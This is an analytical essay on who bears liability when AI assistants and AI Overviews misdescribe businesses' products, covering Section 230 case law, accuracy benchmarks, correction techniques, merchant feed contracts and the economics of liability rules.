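No American court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects a false statement that a chatbot or an AI Overview composed. In August 2026, Crowell & Moring still described its application to summaries as an issue courts had yet to rule on. Likely test cases have not produced a ruling. Google made three arguments for dismissing Robby Starbuck's suit in Delaware, none of them based on Section 230. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) notes that the Georgia court resolved *Walters v. OpenAI* under ordinary defamation law, and that a Florida judge let a suit over a chatbot's alleged harm to a child continue on theories about the product's design.

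It is odd for a defendant to leave out a defence that could end the case. Developers may expect to lose and prefer uncertainty to a bad precedent. They may also be thinking of their other lawsuits, since a developer that tells a copyright judge its model writes new text instead of copying may not want to tell a libel judge that the text came from somebody else. Both explanations are guesses. Volokh and Bambauer, discussing Starbuck's case in July, took the view that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

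The closest ruling, in *Bouck v. Meta*, concerns advertisements. Investors clicked on fraudulent Facebook and Instagram ads and lost money in a scheme that pushed up the price of a Chinese penny stock before the organisers sold their shares. The investors alleged that the scammers had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative, which generates new text and images to promote an advertiser's message. Meta replied that its tools were neutral and that the fraud came from the scammers.

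On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in San Francisco refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, highlights his distinction that a service may "structure the information provided by users" but not create the information itself. He accepted that Meta's tool would not have written the ads without the scammers' instructions, but considered the new language "still the creation of Meta". On the same day, he dismissed a similar suit, *Suddeth v. Meta*, because those claimants complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread ads written by scammers.

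It is easier to deny Section 230 protection for a hallucinated product defect than for the ads in *Bouck*, where scammers gave Meta's tool a fraudulent message to work with. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) suggests one reading in which Section 230 doesn't cover anything new that a model writes, as opposed to text it repeats word for word.

Seeborg also commented on Meta's answer that software, not people, had reviewed the ads. He found this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use the software and couldn't then claim ignorance. Goldman objects that the judge skipped the difficult question of when a machine knows something. If other courts adopted Seeborg's reasoning, a developer that let software handle vendors' complaints would find it harder to deny having received notice.

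*Bouck* is still a weak precedent. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) stresses that the judge had to assume the investors' allegations were true and that his ruling doesn't bind other courts. The investors then lost on June 11. Seeborg reasoned that if Meta had helped write the false statements, the suit was really about securities fraud, and a federal statute barred the investors from bringing it under state law. Another judge dismissed two related suits for the same reason in July. A vendor could also defeat a Section 230 defence and still lose, because it would have to prove negligence, actual malice or whatever else its claim requires.

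Appeals courts also disagree about recommendation algorithms. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, whose region includes Delaware, treated TikTok's selection of videos for a child as TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect. If choosing someone else's video counts as a company's own speech, writing a new sentence surely does too. A New York appeals court rejected the Third Circuit's approach in 2025, but its case, like *Anderson*, involved other people's content.

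### No immediate appeal in the Ninth Circuit

The Ninth Circuit's ruling of August 10, 2026, in the Meta case makes Section 230 somewhat less valuable even where it applies. Thousands of lawsuits accuse Meta and other companies of designing social media to be addictive. The trial judge had rejected part of Meta's Section 230 defence, and Meta wanted to appeal before the case ended. Normally, a defendant can appeal that early only if the law protects it from being sued at all, as it protects some government officials.

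The Ninth Circuit unanimously held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit. Meta had relied on the statute's words "no cause of action may be brought", but the judges read them as overlapping with the ban on liability that follows. The Tenth Circuit reached the same result in 2016.

A judge in the Ninth Circuit can still dismiss a suit under Section 230 at the start. But if the judge refuses, the developer usually has to exchange evidence with the vendor, and perhaps go through a trial, before it can appeal. It can ask for permission to appeal sooner, as Meta did over an earlier order, but the trial judge turned Meta down. A vendor that survives the motion to dismiss therefore has a better chance of seeing the developer's records, and the developer has more reason to settle.

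Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that early dismissal was the whole value of the statute, because the cost of litigation alone can persuade a website to remove lawful posts. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, raises the same concern for small services. Something similar could happen to product descriptions. If a vendor threatens to sue over a model's report that its software loses data, the cheapest response is to suppress the report, even if it is true and buyers need the warning. A vendor that lost only $5,000 poses little threat, though, because a longer case costs it money too.

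### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle the question by amending the statute, but it hasn't. In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to make clear that AI companies have no Section 230 immunity for content their systems generate. Fortune (2025) reports that the Senate blocked it after Senator Ted Cruz objected, and that Hawley has continued to call for repealing Section 230 altogether. *Defamation by chatbot* (Baughman, 2026) reports that no federal legislation on the point had emerged as of February 2026, and none appears to have passed since.

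Brown opposes a blanket exclusion because the right answer depends on the application, the safeguards and what the user asked for. The accounting examples partly support her, because a bill that covered every output of a generative model could expose a developer to liability for quoting a review word for word, while an ordinary search engine that displayed the same quotation would keep its protection.

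The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have made less difference to the vendor than its supporters might expect, because developers have so far hardly used the Section 230 defence it would have removed against claims over their models' own words.

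## Accuracy, correction and product data supplied by vendors

Several of the vendor's claims depend on what the developer knew about an error or could have done to prevent it. Public tests give only a rough idea of how often assistants misdescribe products. Most measure how well an answer served the shopper rather than how fairly it treated the companies whose products it described or left out.

### What the tests count as an error

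In November 2025, OpenAI launched shopping research, a ChatGPT feature that spends a few minutes reading websites and writes a buyer's guide. MediaPost reports that it reached 52% "product accuracy" in OpenAI's own evaluation, compared with 37% for ChatGPT Search. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) defines product accuracy as the share of recommended products that meet the user's requirements, such as price, colour and material. The evaluation used difficult requests with many requirements. OpenAI does not say how many requests it used or who graded the answers.

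Almost half of the recommended products therefore failed at least one requirement, but the model may still have described them correctly. If a shopper wants a laptop for under $1,000 and the assistant recommends one at $1,050, the laptop fails even if the assistant states its price correctly. The measure also doesn't count products that the assistant leaves out. Suppose the assistant omits the accounting software because of the false claim that it corrupts bank records (statement C), and recommends five suitable rivals instead. The assistant would score 100% even though the vendor loses a sale.

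OpenAI suggests using an ordinary ChatGPT answer for simple tasks such as confirming a feature. A question about payroll filing is that kind of task, and the 37% figure is weak evidence about it because the test requests were much harder. The figures are also a year old, from when shopping research ran on a version of GPT-5 mini. Current assistants probably do better, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a newer figure.

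Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, ran a better-documented test of Google's AI Overviews at the request of *The New York Times*. It used SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that OpenAI compiled with the correct answers. Oumi's program entered the questions into Google and saved each Overview and the passages it cited. An OpenAI model then compared each Overview with the correct answer, and Oumi's own model checked whether the cited passages supported each claim. People checked a small sample of the verdicts.

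Oumi ran the test in October and again in February, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives the sample as 4,326 searches and reports that the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%. But among correct answers, the share that readers could not verify through the linked sources also rose, from 37% to 56%. Only 39% of the later Overviews were both correct and fully supported. The cited passages supported 67% of individual claims. Oumi calls the rest hallucinated, though an unsupported claim can still be true, and Google may have used text that Oumi couldn't see.

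Google objected that people don't search for the kinds of facts SimpleQA tests, and that some of the benchmark's answers are wrong. Google prefers a smaller, fact-checked version. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about 3% of each other, which answers the second objection but not the first. Neither set is about products. A small company's feature list is more obscure than most quiz facts, but Google can read the company's website, so the error rate for product questions could be higher or lower than 9%. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) adds that Gemini 3 was Google's most capable model only until May.

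The bigger limitation for vendors is that Oumi graded accuracy only on the question asked. An Overview would count as accurate if it gave the correct founding year of a solar company but added an invented lawsuit. The separate check for whether cited sources support the Overview would flag the lawsuit if no cited passage mentioned it, but would pass a false accusation copied from a cited review.

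A test by *Wired* comes closer to measuring harm to vendors. LLMBase's *ChatGPT Product Recommendations Test Shows Consistent Accuracy Problems* (2026) summarises the test, in which ChatGPT was asked which televisions, headphones and laptops particular publications had recommended and kept replacing the reviewers' choices with other products. This kind of error takes a recommendation away from the company that earned it and gives it to a competitor, though the shopper may be happy with the substitute.

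| Test | Would it catch an invented payroll feature (A)? | Would it catch an invented defect (C)? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's product accuracy | Yes, if the shopper required payroll filing | Not if the assistant leaves the product out |
| Oumi's accuracy score | Only if the question was about payroll | Only if the question was about the defect |
| Oumi's support check | Yes, unless a cited page makes the same mistake | Yes, unless a cited page makes the same mistake |
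| *Wired*'s comparison with reviews | No | Only if it changes which product ChatGPT attributes to the reviewer |

Smarter Sorting's *How We Tested 5 AI Shopping Assistants Across 2,500 Interactions* argues that evaluations rarely check whether facts about the exact product, such as a battery pack's chemistry, are right. A test of harm to vendors would also need to draw products at random, include small companies, compare every factual claim with a verified record, and note whether each mistake would attract or deter buyers.

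### Reading the vendor's page, or declining to answer

Making the model open the vendor's feature list before it answers may not fix statement A. Some assistants can't read a list that the page loads by script, and Oumi's results suggest that a model can have the right pages and still write things those pages don't support.

Other statements need to be checked against sources other than the vendor's page. A company is the best authority on whether its software files payroll taxes, but it has good reason not to mention a fine for leaking customer data. The model should look for an announcement by the regulator to check statement B, and for independent reports of the defect to check statement C. A developer that always took the vendor's word would hide true complaints from buyers.

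The developer can also train a model to decline to answer when its confidence is low. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers about small vendors are wrong, and a cautious setting withholds 200 answers, 70 of which would have been wrong. Errors fall from 100 to 30, but 130 correct answers are also lost, some of which would have brought a vendor customers. The setting doesn't prevent errors made with high confidence, which may include many of the cases where the model confuses two firms.

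An assistant is more useful if it withholds only the claims it doubts. It could recommend the accounting software, say that it couldn't confirm whether the software handles payroll filing, and link to the feature list. The vendor would still get the recommendation, and the buyer would know to check payroll filing.

### Why a corrected falsehood comes back

Once a vendor has complained about a specific statement, the developer can check each answer for that statement before the user sees the answer. The simplest filter looks for particular wording. If it blocks "corrupts records when it imports bank statements", the model can still write that users have lost transactions after connecting their bank, put "data loss reported" in a comparison table, or recommend a rival "because its bank imports are safe". None of these contains the blocked phrase, but any of them could lose the vendor the same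 sale.

Blocking the company's name would be more reliable. Late in 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write certain people's names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal. A private person might welcome such a block, but it would remove a vendor from every recommendation.

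A second model can instead compare the meaning of each answer with a list of disputed claims. It catches more paraphrases but also makes mistakes. Suppose 10,000 answers mention the accounting software and 200 of them repeat statement C. If the filter catches 180 of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the other 9,800, then 98 of the 278 answers it blocks, more than a third, are harmless. Some of those 98 may correctly explain that the rumour is false.

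Retraining is meant to change what the model itself writes. What the model has learned is spread across billions of numbers, so an engineer can't find the vendor's entry and correct it. The developer can train the model further on questions about bank imports paired with correct answers, which makes the false claim less likely in response to similar questions. The change may not carry over to a different question about the same fact, such as "Which accounting programs have lost customers' data?"

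These repairs are made for one version of a system. The developer trains a new model on a new collection of text, which may still contain the page that caused the confusion. It may also contain posts by people who believed the original answer, like the Reddit user who repeated the invented lawsuit against Wolf River Electric. Corrective examples help the new model only if the developer uses them again. A word filter may stay in place but no longer work, because the new model phrases the claim differently.

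An old correction may stop working even when a model improves overall. Google's move to Gemini 3 made AI Overviews more accurate but, by Oumi's measure, less well supported. James Keene's lawsuit alleges that, a year after he first complained, Google's AI again described him as serving a life sentence. A developer could guard against repeated errors by keeping a list of confirmed falsehoods and asking every new model about each one in a dozen different ways before release. Software companies routinely run similar tests for bugs they have already fixed.

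### What a vendor can do about an error

The quickest option is the feedback button beside the answer. It is free, but it only reports a single conversation, and the vendor usually gets no reply. A legal removal request takes longer to prepare and is more likely to reach someone who can act on it. The vendor should include the question, the date, the complete answer and evidence that the statement is false, since the answer's wording may have changed by the time anyone looks. The request can also serve as notice, which strengthens several legal claims.

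Developers don't appear to publish how many complaints they receive from businesses, how many they accept or how long a correction takes. The public cases vary widely. Feature Upvote got a wrong AI Overview corrected within days. The Munich publishers found a similar accusation eight days after their first complaint, and Google asked them for more information two weeks after that. The doctor in the Aachen case had no success until a court intervened. People who sue or write articles aren't a representative sample, so these cases can't establish a typical response time or success rate.

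Vendors can also make their websites easier for a model to read. For statement A, the accounting vendor could add "does not file payroll taxes" to its feature list in plain text, which would also help human customers. Microsoft's *Prepare for the Age of AI Shopping* gives similar advice, on the grounds that AI agents reading pages designed for people often have to infer product details and can get them wrong. Microsoft sells advertising to these companies, but the explanation is reasonable. The approach suits statement B less well, because a page headed "We were never fined for a data leak" would alarm customers who had never heard the rumour and put the company's name beside the accusation in one more place.

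Monitoring services put questions to several assistants at regular intervals and alert the vendor when the answers change. They can find errors that customers never mention, but only if they ask enough questions. If 2% of answers about the software contain the invented defect, a service that asks 50 questions has a 64% chance of finding it. The service needs about 150 questions to reach 95%, and must repeat the test for each assistant and each type of question. The vendor pays for this, so even successful monitoring adds to what other people's mistakes cost it.

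### Sending the data directly

A product feed is a file that lists a vendor's products, prices, stock and features in a fixed format, so a program doesn't have to extract them from a web page. Retailers have sent feeds to search engines for years. OpenAI now accepts them for ChatGPT and promises "more complete, relevant, and up-to-date information" as a result in *Powering product discovery in ChatGPT*.

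A product data feed works well for correcting wrong prices and missing specifications, but it doesn't control the sentence the shopper reads. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, says it supplies product data to AI companies but that each of them "controls the final ranking, wording, and shopping experience". A model can receive a correct feed and still repeat a false review from elsewhere. A feed also has no field for correcting a false claim that a regulator fined the company.

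Merchants also may not know whom to ask for help. OpenAI's *Shopping from Shopify merchants in ChatGPT* refers them to Shopify's guidance and warns that OpenAI's support staff cannot manage their catalogues. But if the catalogue is right and ChatGPT's description is wrong, changing the catalogue won't help, and Shopify doesn't control the description.

### What vendors agree to when they join

A vendor that sends OpenAI a product feed agrees to the Merchant Feed Terms, which OpenAI (2026) published on June 15. The vendor warrants that its information "is and will remain complete, correct and current". OpenAI may modify the material and doesn't have to use any of it. If the feed and the vendor's website disagree, the vendor must help resolve the discrepancy if OpenAI asks. The terms don't require OpenAI to fix discrepancies between the feed and what ChatGPT writes.

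Suppose the accounting vendor joins and its feed correctly omits payroll filing, but ChatGPT tells shoppers that the software files payroll taxes. OpenAI has probably not broken the contract, because it never promised an accurate summary. If the vendor finds another basis for a claim, the terms cap OpenAI's total liability at $1,000, which is what Statement A costs the vendor in ten days. The terms also exclude lost profits unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. The cap has no such exception, but California law governs the contract and doesn't allow a company to limit its liability for wilfully harming someone. A vendor whose complaint OpenAI had knowingly ignored might therefore recover more than $1,000.

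The merchant's own liability has no cap. The merchant must defend OpenAI and pay OpenAI's costs when a third party brings a claim "arising out of or related to" the merchant's content. For example, a competitor whose software does file payroll taxes might sue OpenAI for false advertising over ChatGPT's answer. OpenAI could argue that the answer summarised the vendor's feed and ask the vendor to pay for the defence. The vendor would reply that the false claim was not in its feed. The vendor has the better argument about who caused the error, but "related to" is broad enough to make the outcome uncertain.

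Disputes go to arbitration in San Francisco, where the loser pays the winner's reasonable legal fees. The merchant also waives any claim for an injunction that would require OpenAI to modify or stop providing a service. This waiver is in the section on ending the contract, so the merchant could argue that it applies only when a merchant leaves. On OpenAI's broader reading, the merchant would have given up the kind of order that the Munich publishers won against Google. Leaving the programme requires 30 days' notice and doesn't cancel the liability cap, the indemnity or the waiver.

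Joining could still help the vendor prove its case, although the claim would be worth much less. OpenAI would have the correct feature list in its own system, so it would be harder for OpenAI to argue that checking the answer was impractical. But a feed is weaker evidence than a complaint, because it doesn't identify a particular answer as false.

Google's *Shopify Merchant Addendum*, which covers shops that sell through its AI Mode, divides the work similarly. The merchant supplies the item information, remains the seller and handles "all customer or product related issues". Google takes no responsibility for any issue related to an order. If AI Mode invents a feature and the customer returns the product, the merchant has to deal with the return. That disclaimer protects Google less when AI Mode invents a defect that drives shoppers away, because there is no order. The addendum has no indemnity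 clause and leaves that subject to Google's general Merchant Center terms. Google revised those terms in June 2026 for the first time in several years, according to *Google Expands Merchant Data Usage in New Merchant Center Terms* by the marketing agency Searchen.

Many merchants reach these services through Shopify, which adds a third contract. Shopify's *Agentic Storefronts Supplemental Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on October 6, cover sales through other companies' AI services.

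| | OpenAI's feed | Google's AI checkout | Shopify's AI storefronts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the product data | Merchant, by warranty | Merchant | Merchant, who confirms its rights to the material |
| Covers claims by third parties | Merchant | Set by Google's general terms | Set by Shopify's general terms, which also apply here |
| Wrong summary of correct data | No promise of accuracy, and a $1,000 cap | No promise of accuracy, and the merchant handles returns | Shopify isn't liable for what the AI services do |

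The e-commerce company Commerce goes further with the AI tools it provides to merchants. Its *AI Features Addendum* makes the merchant responsible for the accuracy of the text those tools produce from the merchant's data. That is easier to defend than it sounds, because the merchant can read the text before publishing it, which it cannot do with an answer in ChatGPT.

### Joining by default, and staying out

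A merchant can enter some of these arrangements without doing anything. Shopify's *A new home for Agentic Storefronts in your admin* (2026) told merchants in May that their products were "automatically accessible" to services such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft's *Conversations that convert* announced that Microsoft would enrol Shopify merchants in Copilot's checkout unless they opted out in time. Under Shopify's terms, a merchant accepts Google's, Microsoft's or Meta's conditions for each of that company's services switched on in its shop. When Shopify adds another service, a merchant that continues to take part also accepts the terms of the company that provides it.

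OpenAI isn't on Shopify's list, so a Shopify merchant whose products appear in ChatGPT hasn't necessarily accepted the $1,000 cap. American courts also generally want evidence that a business had reasonable notice of the terms and acted to accept them. A merchant that never opened the settings page could argue that it isn't bound by them, though the argument would be weaker after months of accepting orders. These merchants are still better informed than the shops that discovered Amazon's listings through unexpected orders, because they have a contract with Shopify and can turn the feature off.

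A vendor that doesn't supply product data has no data contract with the developer. It keeps whatever tort claims it has, without the contract's liability cap or duty to indemnify. The assistant can still describe its products from web pages, reviews and training text, so misdescriptions remain possible and may be more likely. The vendor may also lose sales, since Microsoft tells businesses that AI can only "reliably surface" products that are in their feed. The payments consultancy Merchant Cost Consulting reports that Amazon has blocked ChatGPT from reading its catalogue. Shoppers go to Amazon anyway, but an unknown software company needs the exposure.

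Some vendors can't send OpenAI their own product data. A manufacturer that sells only through shops depends on the feeds those shops send. If a shop lists a feature the product lacks, the shop has broken its warranty to OpenAI, but OpenAI's terms give outsiders no right to enforce it. The manufacturer would have to pursue the shop, which is also its customer, and OpenAI could argue that Section 230 protects it for displaying the shop's words. Solar installers and restaurants may have no product catalogue to send, and the false statements that hurt Wolf River Electric and Anna Mae's were about the businesses themselves.

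## Which liability rules make accuracy worth paying for

A developer that learns about a false product description can pay to correct it or leave it alone. If it cares only about money, it will correct the description when that costs less than the loss it expects to suffer itself. The vendor's loss affects this decision only if the vendor can make the developer pay for it.

Statement A, the invented payroll feature, costs the accounting vendor $3,000 a month. Suppose the developer can keep the statement out of its model's answers for $500 a month, including rechecking when the model changes. Suppose also that users who discover the mistake rely on the assistant less, which costs the developer $300 a month. All these figures are invented.

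Correcting the statement is a good use of $500, because it prevents more than $3,000 of harm. But a developer that faces no liability would save only $300 by spending $500, so it does nothing. Strict liability may not change that, because some vendors will never notice the false statement and others won't think a claim is worth the trouble.

| Vendors that recover their loss | Expected damages | Lost users | Developer's total expected loss | Does it pay $500 to correct? |
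|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $300 | $300 | No |
| 1 in 20 | $150 | $300 | $450 | No |
| 1 in 4 | $750 | $300 | $1,050 | Yes |

The developer changes its decision when about one vendor in 15 recovers, because a fifteenth of $3,000 is the missing $200. Strict liability applies in both of the last two rows, so the wording of the rule matters less here than how many vendors recover under it.

The result also depends on the cost of correction. If a better filter cut it to $250, the developer would correct the statement even with no liability. If correction cost $2,000, more than half of vendors would have to recover their losses before the developer had reason to correct it. But legal rules most directly affect the share of vendors that recover. In the United States that share is probably close to zero, since no court appears to have awarded damages for a chatbot's libel.

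Statement C, the invented defect in bank imports, is harder to deal with. The developer loses no users over it, because the buyers it scares away never find out that it was false. A $500 correction pays for itself only if at least one vendor in ten recovers its $5,000 loss from the developer, and fewer than one in ten notice this kind of error.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual economic answer to such problems. Liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply, and a party that could reduce the harm but bears none of it will do too little. Only the developer can change the model's answers, but the vendor knows best whether its software files payroll taxes. A sensible rule would therefore leave the vendor some reason to publish a clear feature list and report mistakes, and give the developer a reason to act on those reports.

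### Five rules for the same error

| Rule | Who pays | What the vendor must prove | Effect on small vendors | Effect on useful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Vendor | Nothing, as it has no claim | They bear every loss | No legal reason to withhold any |
| Negligence | Developer if careless, otherwise vendor | Falsehood, carelessness and loss | Proof can cost more than the loss | Some extra caution |
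| Strict liability | Developer | Falsehood and loss | Claims are simpler, but they must still prove lost sales | Strong reason to avoid obscure companies |
| Liability after notice | Vendor until it complains, then the developer if it doesn't act | Notice, falsehood, inaction and later loss | They have to find the error | True criticism may disappear |
| Fixed damages | Developer, at a set price | Falsehood, but not the size of the loss | Even a small claim may be worth bringing | Bulk claims could make developers cautious |

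Economists often expect negligence and strict liability to produce the same level of care. Palmer, in *Liability for Negligently Performed Financial Services*, illustrates the negligence side with a water main that might flood a neighbour's land and do $1,000 of damage. Without precautions, the chance of a leak is 20%. Spending $50 cuts it to 10%, and spending $300 removes it. Precautions and expected damage together come to $200 if the owner spends nothing, $150 if she spends $50 and $300 if she spends $300, so $50 is the right amount to spend. Under a negligence rule, an owner who spends $50 owes nothing even if the pipe leaks. Under strict liability she would pay for any leak, but spending $50 would still give her the lowest expected total.

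This assumes a court can tell how much care the developer took. A vendor would have to prove what the developer knew, what it tested and what a different design would have cost. Suppose one vendor in four sues, but only one in five of those can prove carelessness. Then one vendor in 20 recovers, and the developer's expected loss is again $450, so it leaves statement A uncorrected.

*Acting with AI* (2026) notes that knowing about hallucinations in general doesn't settle how much of the blame belongs to each party, even though it may be enough to create some duty of care.

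Strict liability avoids the argument about whether the developer took enough care. It also gives the developer a reason to look for errors that nobody has reported. If one vendor in four recovers damages, an uncorrected error costs the developer $1,050 on average and a correction costs $500, so it is worth spending up to $550 to find each one. The developer can find errors more easily than a vendor can, because it can test thousands of product descriptions at once, while a vendor has to monitor every assistant separately.

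American courts might not keep such a rule strict for long. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts how they adopted strict liability for defective products because injured people struggled to prove negligence, then gradually brought back much of the negligence inquiry. The paper still considers liability without fault a workable option for AI. For it to help a vendor whose product was misdescribed, however, the economic loss rule would also have to change.

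### Volokh's proposal for notice and blocking

Eugene Volokh's draft of "Large Libel Models?" bases a more modest rule on existing defamation law. A developer can't know in advance which people its model will defame, but it can find out when one of them complains. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* gives the example of R.R., a man about whom a chatbot invented a federal prosecution and quotations from news articles. When R.R. complains, the developer can search the publications and court records and see that he is right.

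Volokh would then expect the developer to add the false claim to a list and have a program check the model's answers against it. The developer wouldn't have to retrain the model. If the developer did nothing and the model kept repeating the claim, the developer would be publishing something it knew to be false. If it took reasonable steps to block the claim, it wouldn't be liable for knowing defamation, even if some versions got through.

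He admits that such a filter would block some harmless sentences and miss some libellous ones. But he thinks the developer should have to prove that filtering is impractical, and he doubts that a company whose model can nearly reach the 90th percentile on the bar exam could prove it. He isn't worried about users who trick the model into repeating a blocked claim, because few people would bother and those who did would have good reason to distrust the result.

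Volokh compares the developer to a bookshop or newsstand, which can be liable for selling a libellous publication once it knows the contents. He considers this the minimum liability, since a developer also built the program that wrote the libel.

In the invented example, notice makes a large difference because the developer then knows that a particular vendor is watching and has evidence. If the developer thinks that a vendor whose complaint it ignores has a 50% chance of recovering $3,000, it expects to lose $1,800, including $300 from lost users. That is well above the $500 cost of a correction. The vendor doesn't have to prove anything about how the model works.

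The weakness is that the developer gains nothing by looking for errors before vendors complain. If statements like A affect 100 vendors and 20 of them complain, the developer corrects 20 errors and the other 80 vendors keep losing a total of $240,000 a month. The developer may even prefer not to look, because its own test results could show that it knew about the errors.

In a Jotwell review of Volokh's article, the tort scholar John Goldberg raises a similar concern about proof. Someone who loses a job because an employer read an AI libel has a strong claim. Someone who hears from a friend that a chatbot defames them, but doesn't know who else has seen it, will struggle to show that it caused any loss. Volokh worries about too much liability, whereas Goldberg thinks it is more reasonable to fear too little. He also expects the technology industry to ask Congress for protection as soon as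 it loses a few cases.

### Complaints about true statements

A notice rule can also help vendors whose products are defective. Suppose the accounting software really does corrupt bank records and the vendor complains anyway. Investigating properly might cost the developer $200, while blocking the sentence costs $10. The buyers who lose the warning can't sue the developer for leaving it out, and most will never know it existed. A developer that considers only its own costs will block the sentence.

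The federal appeals court in *Zeran* refused to hold online services liable for posts they had been notified about. One reason was that a service could be liable for keeping a post but not for removing it, so its safest course would be to remove whatever anyone complained about.

Volokh is inclined to think that if a model accurately reports an allegation from a credible source and the subject disputes it, the developer shouldn't have to investigate who is right. This exemption would cover a software magazine's test of the bank imports, but not a defect that appears in no source. It is valuable because it lets a developer keep a true warning without fear of being sued, but a developer that wants to avoid complaints can still block the warning.

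Stricter requirements for complaints would discourage some abuse. The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025) proposes that a complaint should include the exact prompt and output and explain what is false. The developer would be liable only if it then failed to act reasonably and the claimant suffered actual harm. A vendor with a screenshot could file such a complaint, but one that had only heard about the answer from a customer might not.

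The law could also penalise false complaints. Under US copyright law, someone who knowingly misrepresents that a post infringes copyright can owe damages to the person who posted it, who can also object and ask the service to restore the post. An AI answer has no poster to object to its removal. In the case of the warning about bank imports, the magazine whose test it summarised may never find out that the warning has gone. A developer could publish the complaints it accepts so that reviewers and competitors could challenge them, but this would also spread the accusations that honest vendors wanted removed.

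### A fixed price for an uncorrected error

Fixed damages would help with the problem Goldberg describes, because the vendor wouldn't have to count the customers who stayed away. The amount needn't match the vendor's loss. If a statute set damages at $1,000 for each month a false statement remained uncorrected, and one vendor in four claimed, the developer would expect to pay $250. Adding the $300 in lost users brings its expected loss to $550, just enough to justify the correction. If only one vendor in 20 claimed, the statute would have to set damages above $4,000.

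A statute could make claims more common by letting vendors bring them cheaply, for instance in a small claims court. Otherwise legal fees would use up most of the benefit, since even eight months of statement A costs the vendor only $24,000. Palmer points out that liability leaves society worse off if running the system costs more than the harm it prevents.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets American consumers dispute entries in their credit files. The credit bureau generally has 30 days to investigate, although it can dismiss frivolous disputes. For wilful violations of the Act, consumers can claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving how much they lost. The Act protects individuals, so a vendor whose accounting product is misdescribed can't use it.

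*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) shows a limit of this approach. The credit bureau TransUnion used name-matching software that wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. The Supreme Court let the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to potential creditors seek damages over the false flags. The other 6,332 couldn't sue over them in federal court, because nobody outside the company had seen the false information during the period at issue. A vendor claiming a fixed sum would probably also have to show that someone else had received the false answer.

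If anything, defamation law is moving away from awarding damages without proof of harm. The Constitution already restricts these presumed damages, and Goldberg notes that a 2023 draft of the new Restatement proposed replacing them with nominal damages, a token sum.

Fixed damages would also attract people who look for errors for profit. A company could ask a chatbot about 10,000 businesses, find mistakes in 1% of the answers and sign up those 100 businesses as clients. At $1,000 each, the claims would be worth $100,000 a month, even if hardly any buyers had seen the answers.

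Combining fixed damages with notice would deal with most of this. If the developer had, say, 14 days to respond before it owed anything, professional error-hunters would have to send it a list of its mistakes first, and it could correct them and pay nothing. An honest vendor with a modest loss would have a claim worth bringing if the developer ignored the complaint. This wouldn't compensate anyone for losses before the complaint, and the developer would be more tempted to block true statements. To reduce that temptation, the developer should owe nothing for a statement it keeps after a reasonable check.

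### When leaving a vendor out is cheapest

The developer also has a third option, which is to stop mentioning the vendor. Suppose this costs $400 a month because a few users notice that the assistant's recommendations have become less helpful. Without liability, the developer still leaves statement A alone, since that costs only $300. Under strict liability, it drops the vendor if one vendor in 20 recovers, because leaving the false statement up then costs $450. It also drops the vendor if one in four recovers, because that costs $100 less than a correction.

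If the assistant had been bringing the vendor $4,000 a month in profit from other customers, the vendor was $1,000 a month ahead after support tickets and refunds, and liability has now cost it that $1,000. A famous accounting program would fare better, because users would quickly notice if it were missing and the developer would pay for the correction. None of the five rules prevents the developer from leaving a product out, since no company has a right to be recommended.

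A developer can lose very little by omitting information because it receives little of the value its answers create. A chatbot might save a business hundreds of dollars by suggesting the right software but earn its developer only a few cents from the conversation. In a 1980 article on negligent misrepresentation, which Palmer discusses, William Bishop pointed out that people who produce information often can't charge everyone who benefits from it. An auditor's report, for example, may help lenders who never paid for it. If the auditor has to compensate all of them when the report is wrong but earns nothing from them when it is right, it will produce too few reports. Limiting the auditor's liability makes up for some of the missing income.

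Schäfer (2002), in *Liability of Experts and the Boundary between Tort and Contract*, compares information to a map of shallow water displayed by a sailing club. One member's use of the map leaves no less of it for the others. If the expert who provides such information is liable to everyone who uses it, the price rises for whoever commissions it, while the other users still pay nothing. Some information worth having may therefore never be produced.

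Strict liability might lead developers of AI assistants to leave out obscure companies altogether, because many of the people who benefit from the answers pay little or nothing, and developers can't be sure which descriptions of small companies are wrong. This is a powerful argument against it. Requiring notice would reduce the problem, because only vendors that complained would risk being left out. A vendor that feared this could decide to give a few refunds rather than complain.

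The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* sets out the argument that an uncertain answer can be a useful start to someone's research. Volokh considers this perhaps the strongest argument for immunity. A buyer may be glad of a list of six accounting programs even if one entry contains a mistake. According to Goldberg, Volokh considered a legal privilege for such preliminary information, like the protection many states give to people who report suspected child abuse. He rejected it as too broad. Officials know they must investigate a report of abuse, but people often act on an AI answer without checking it.

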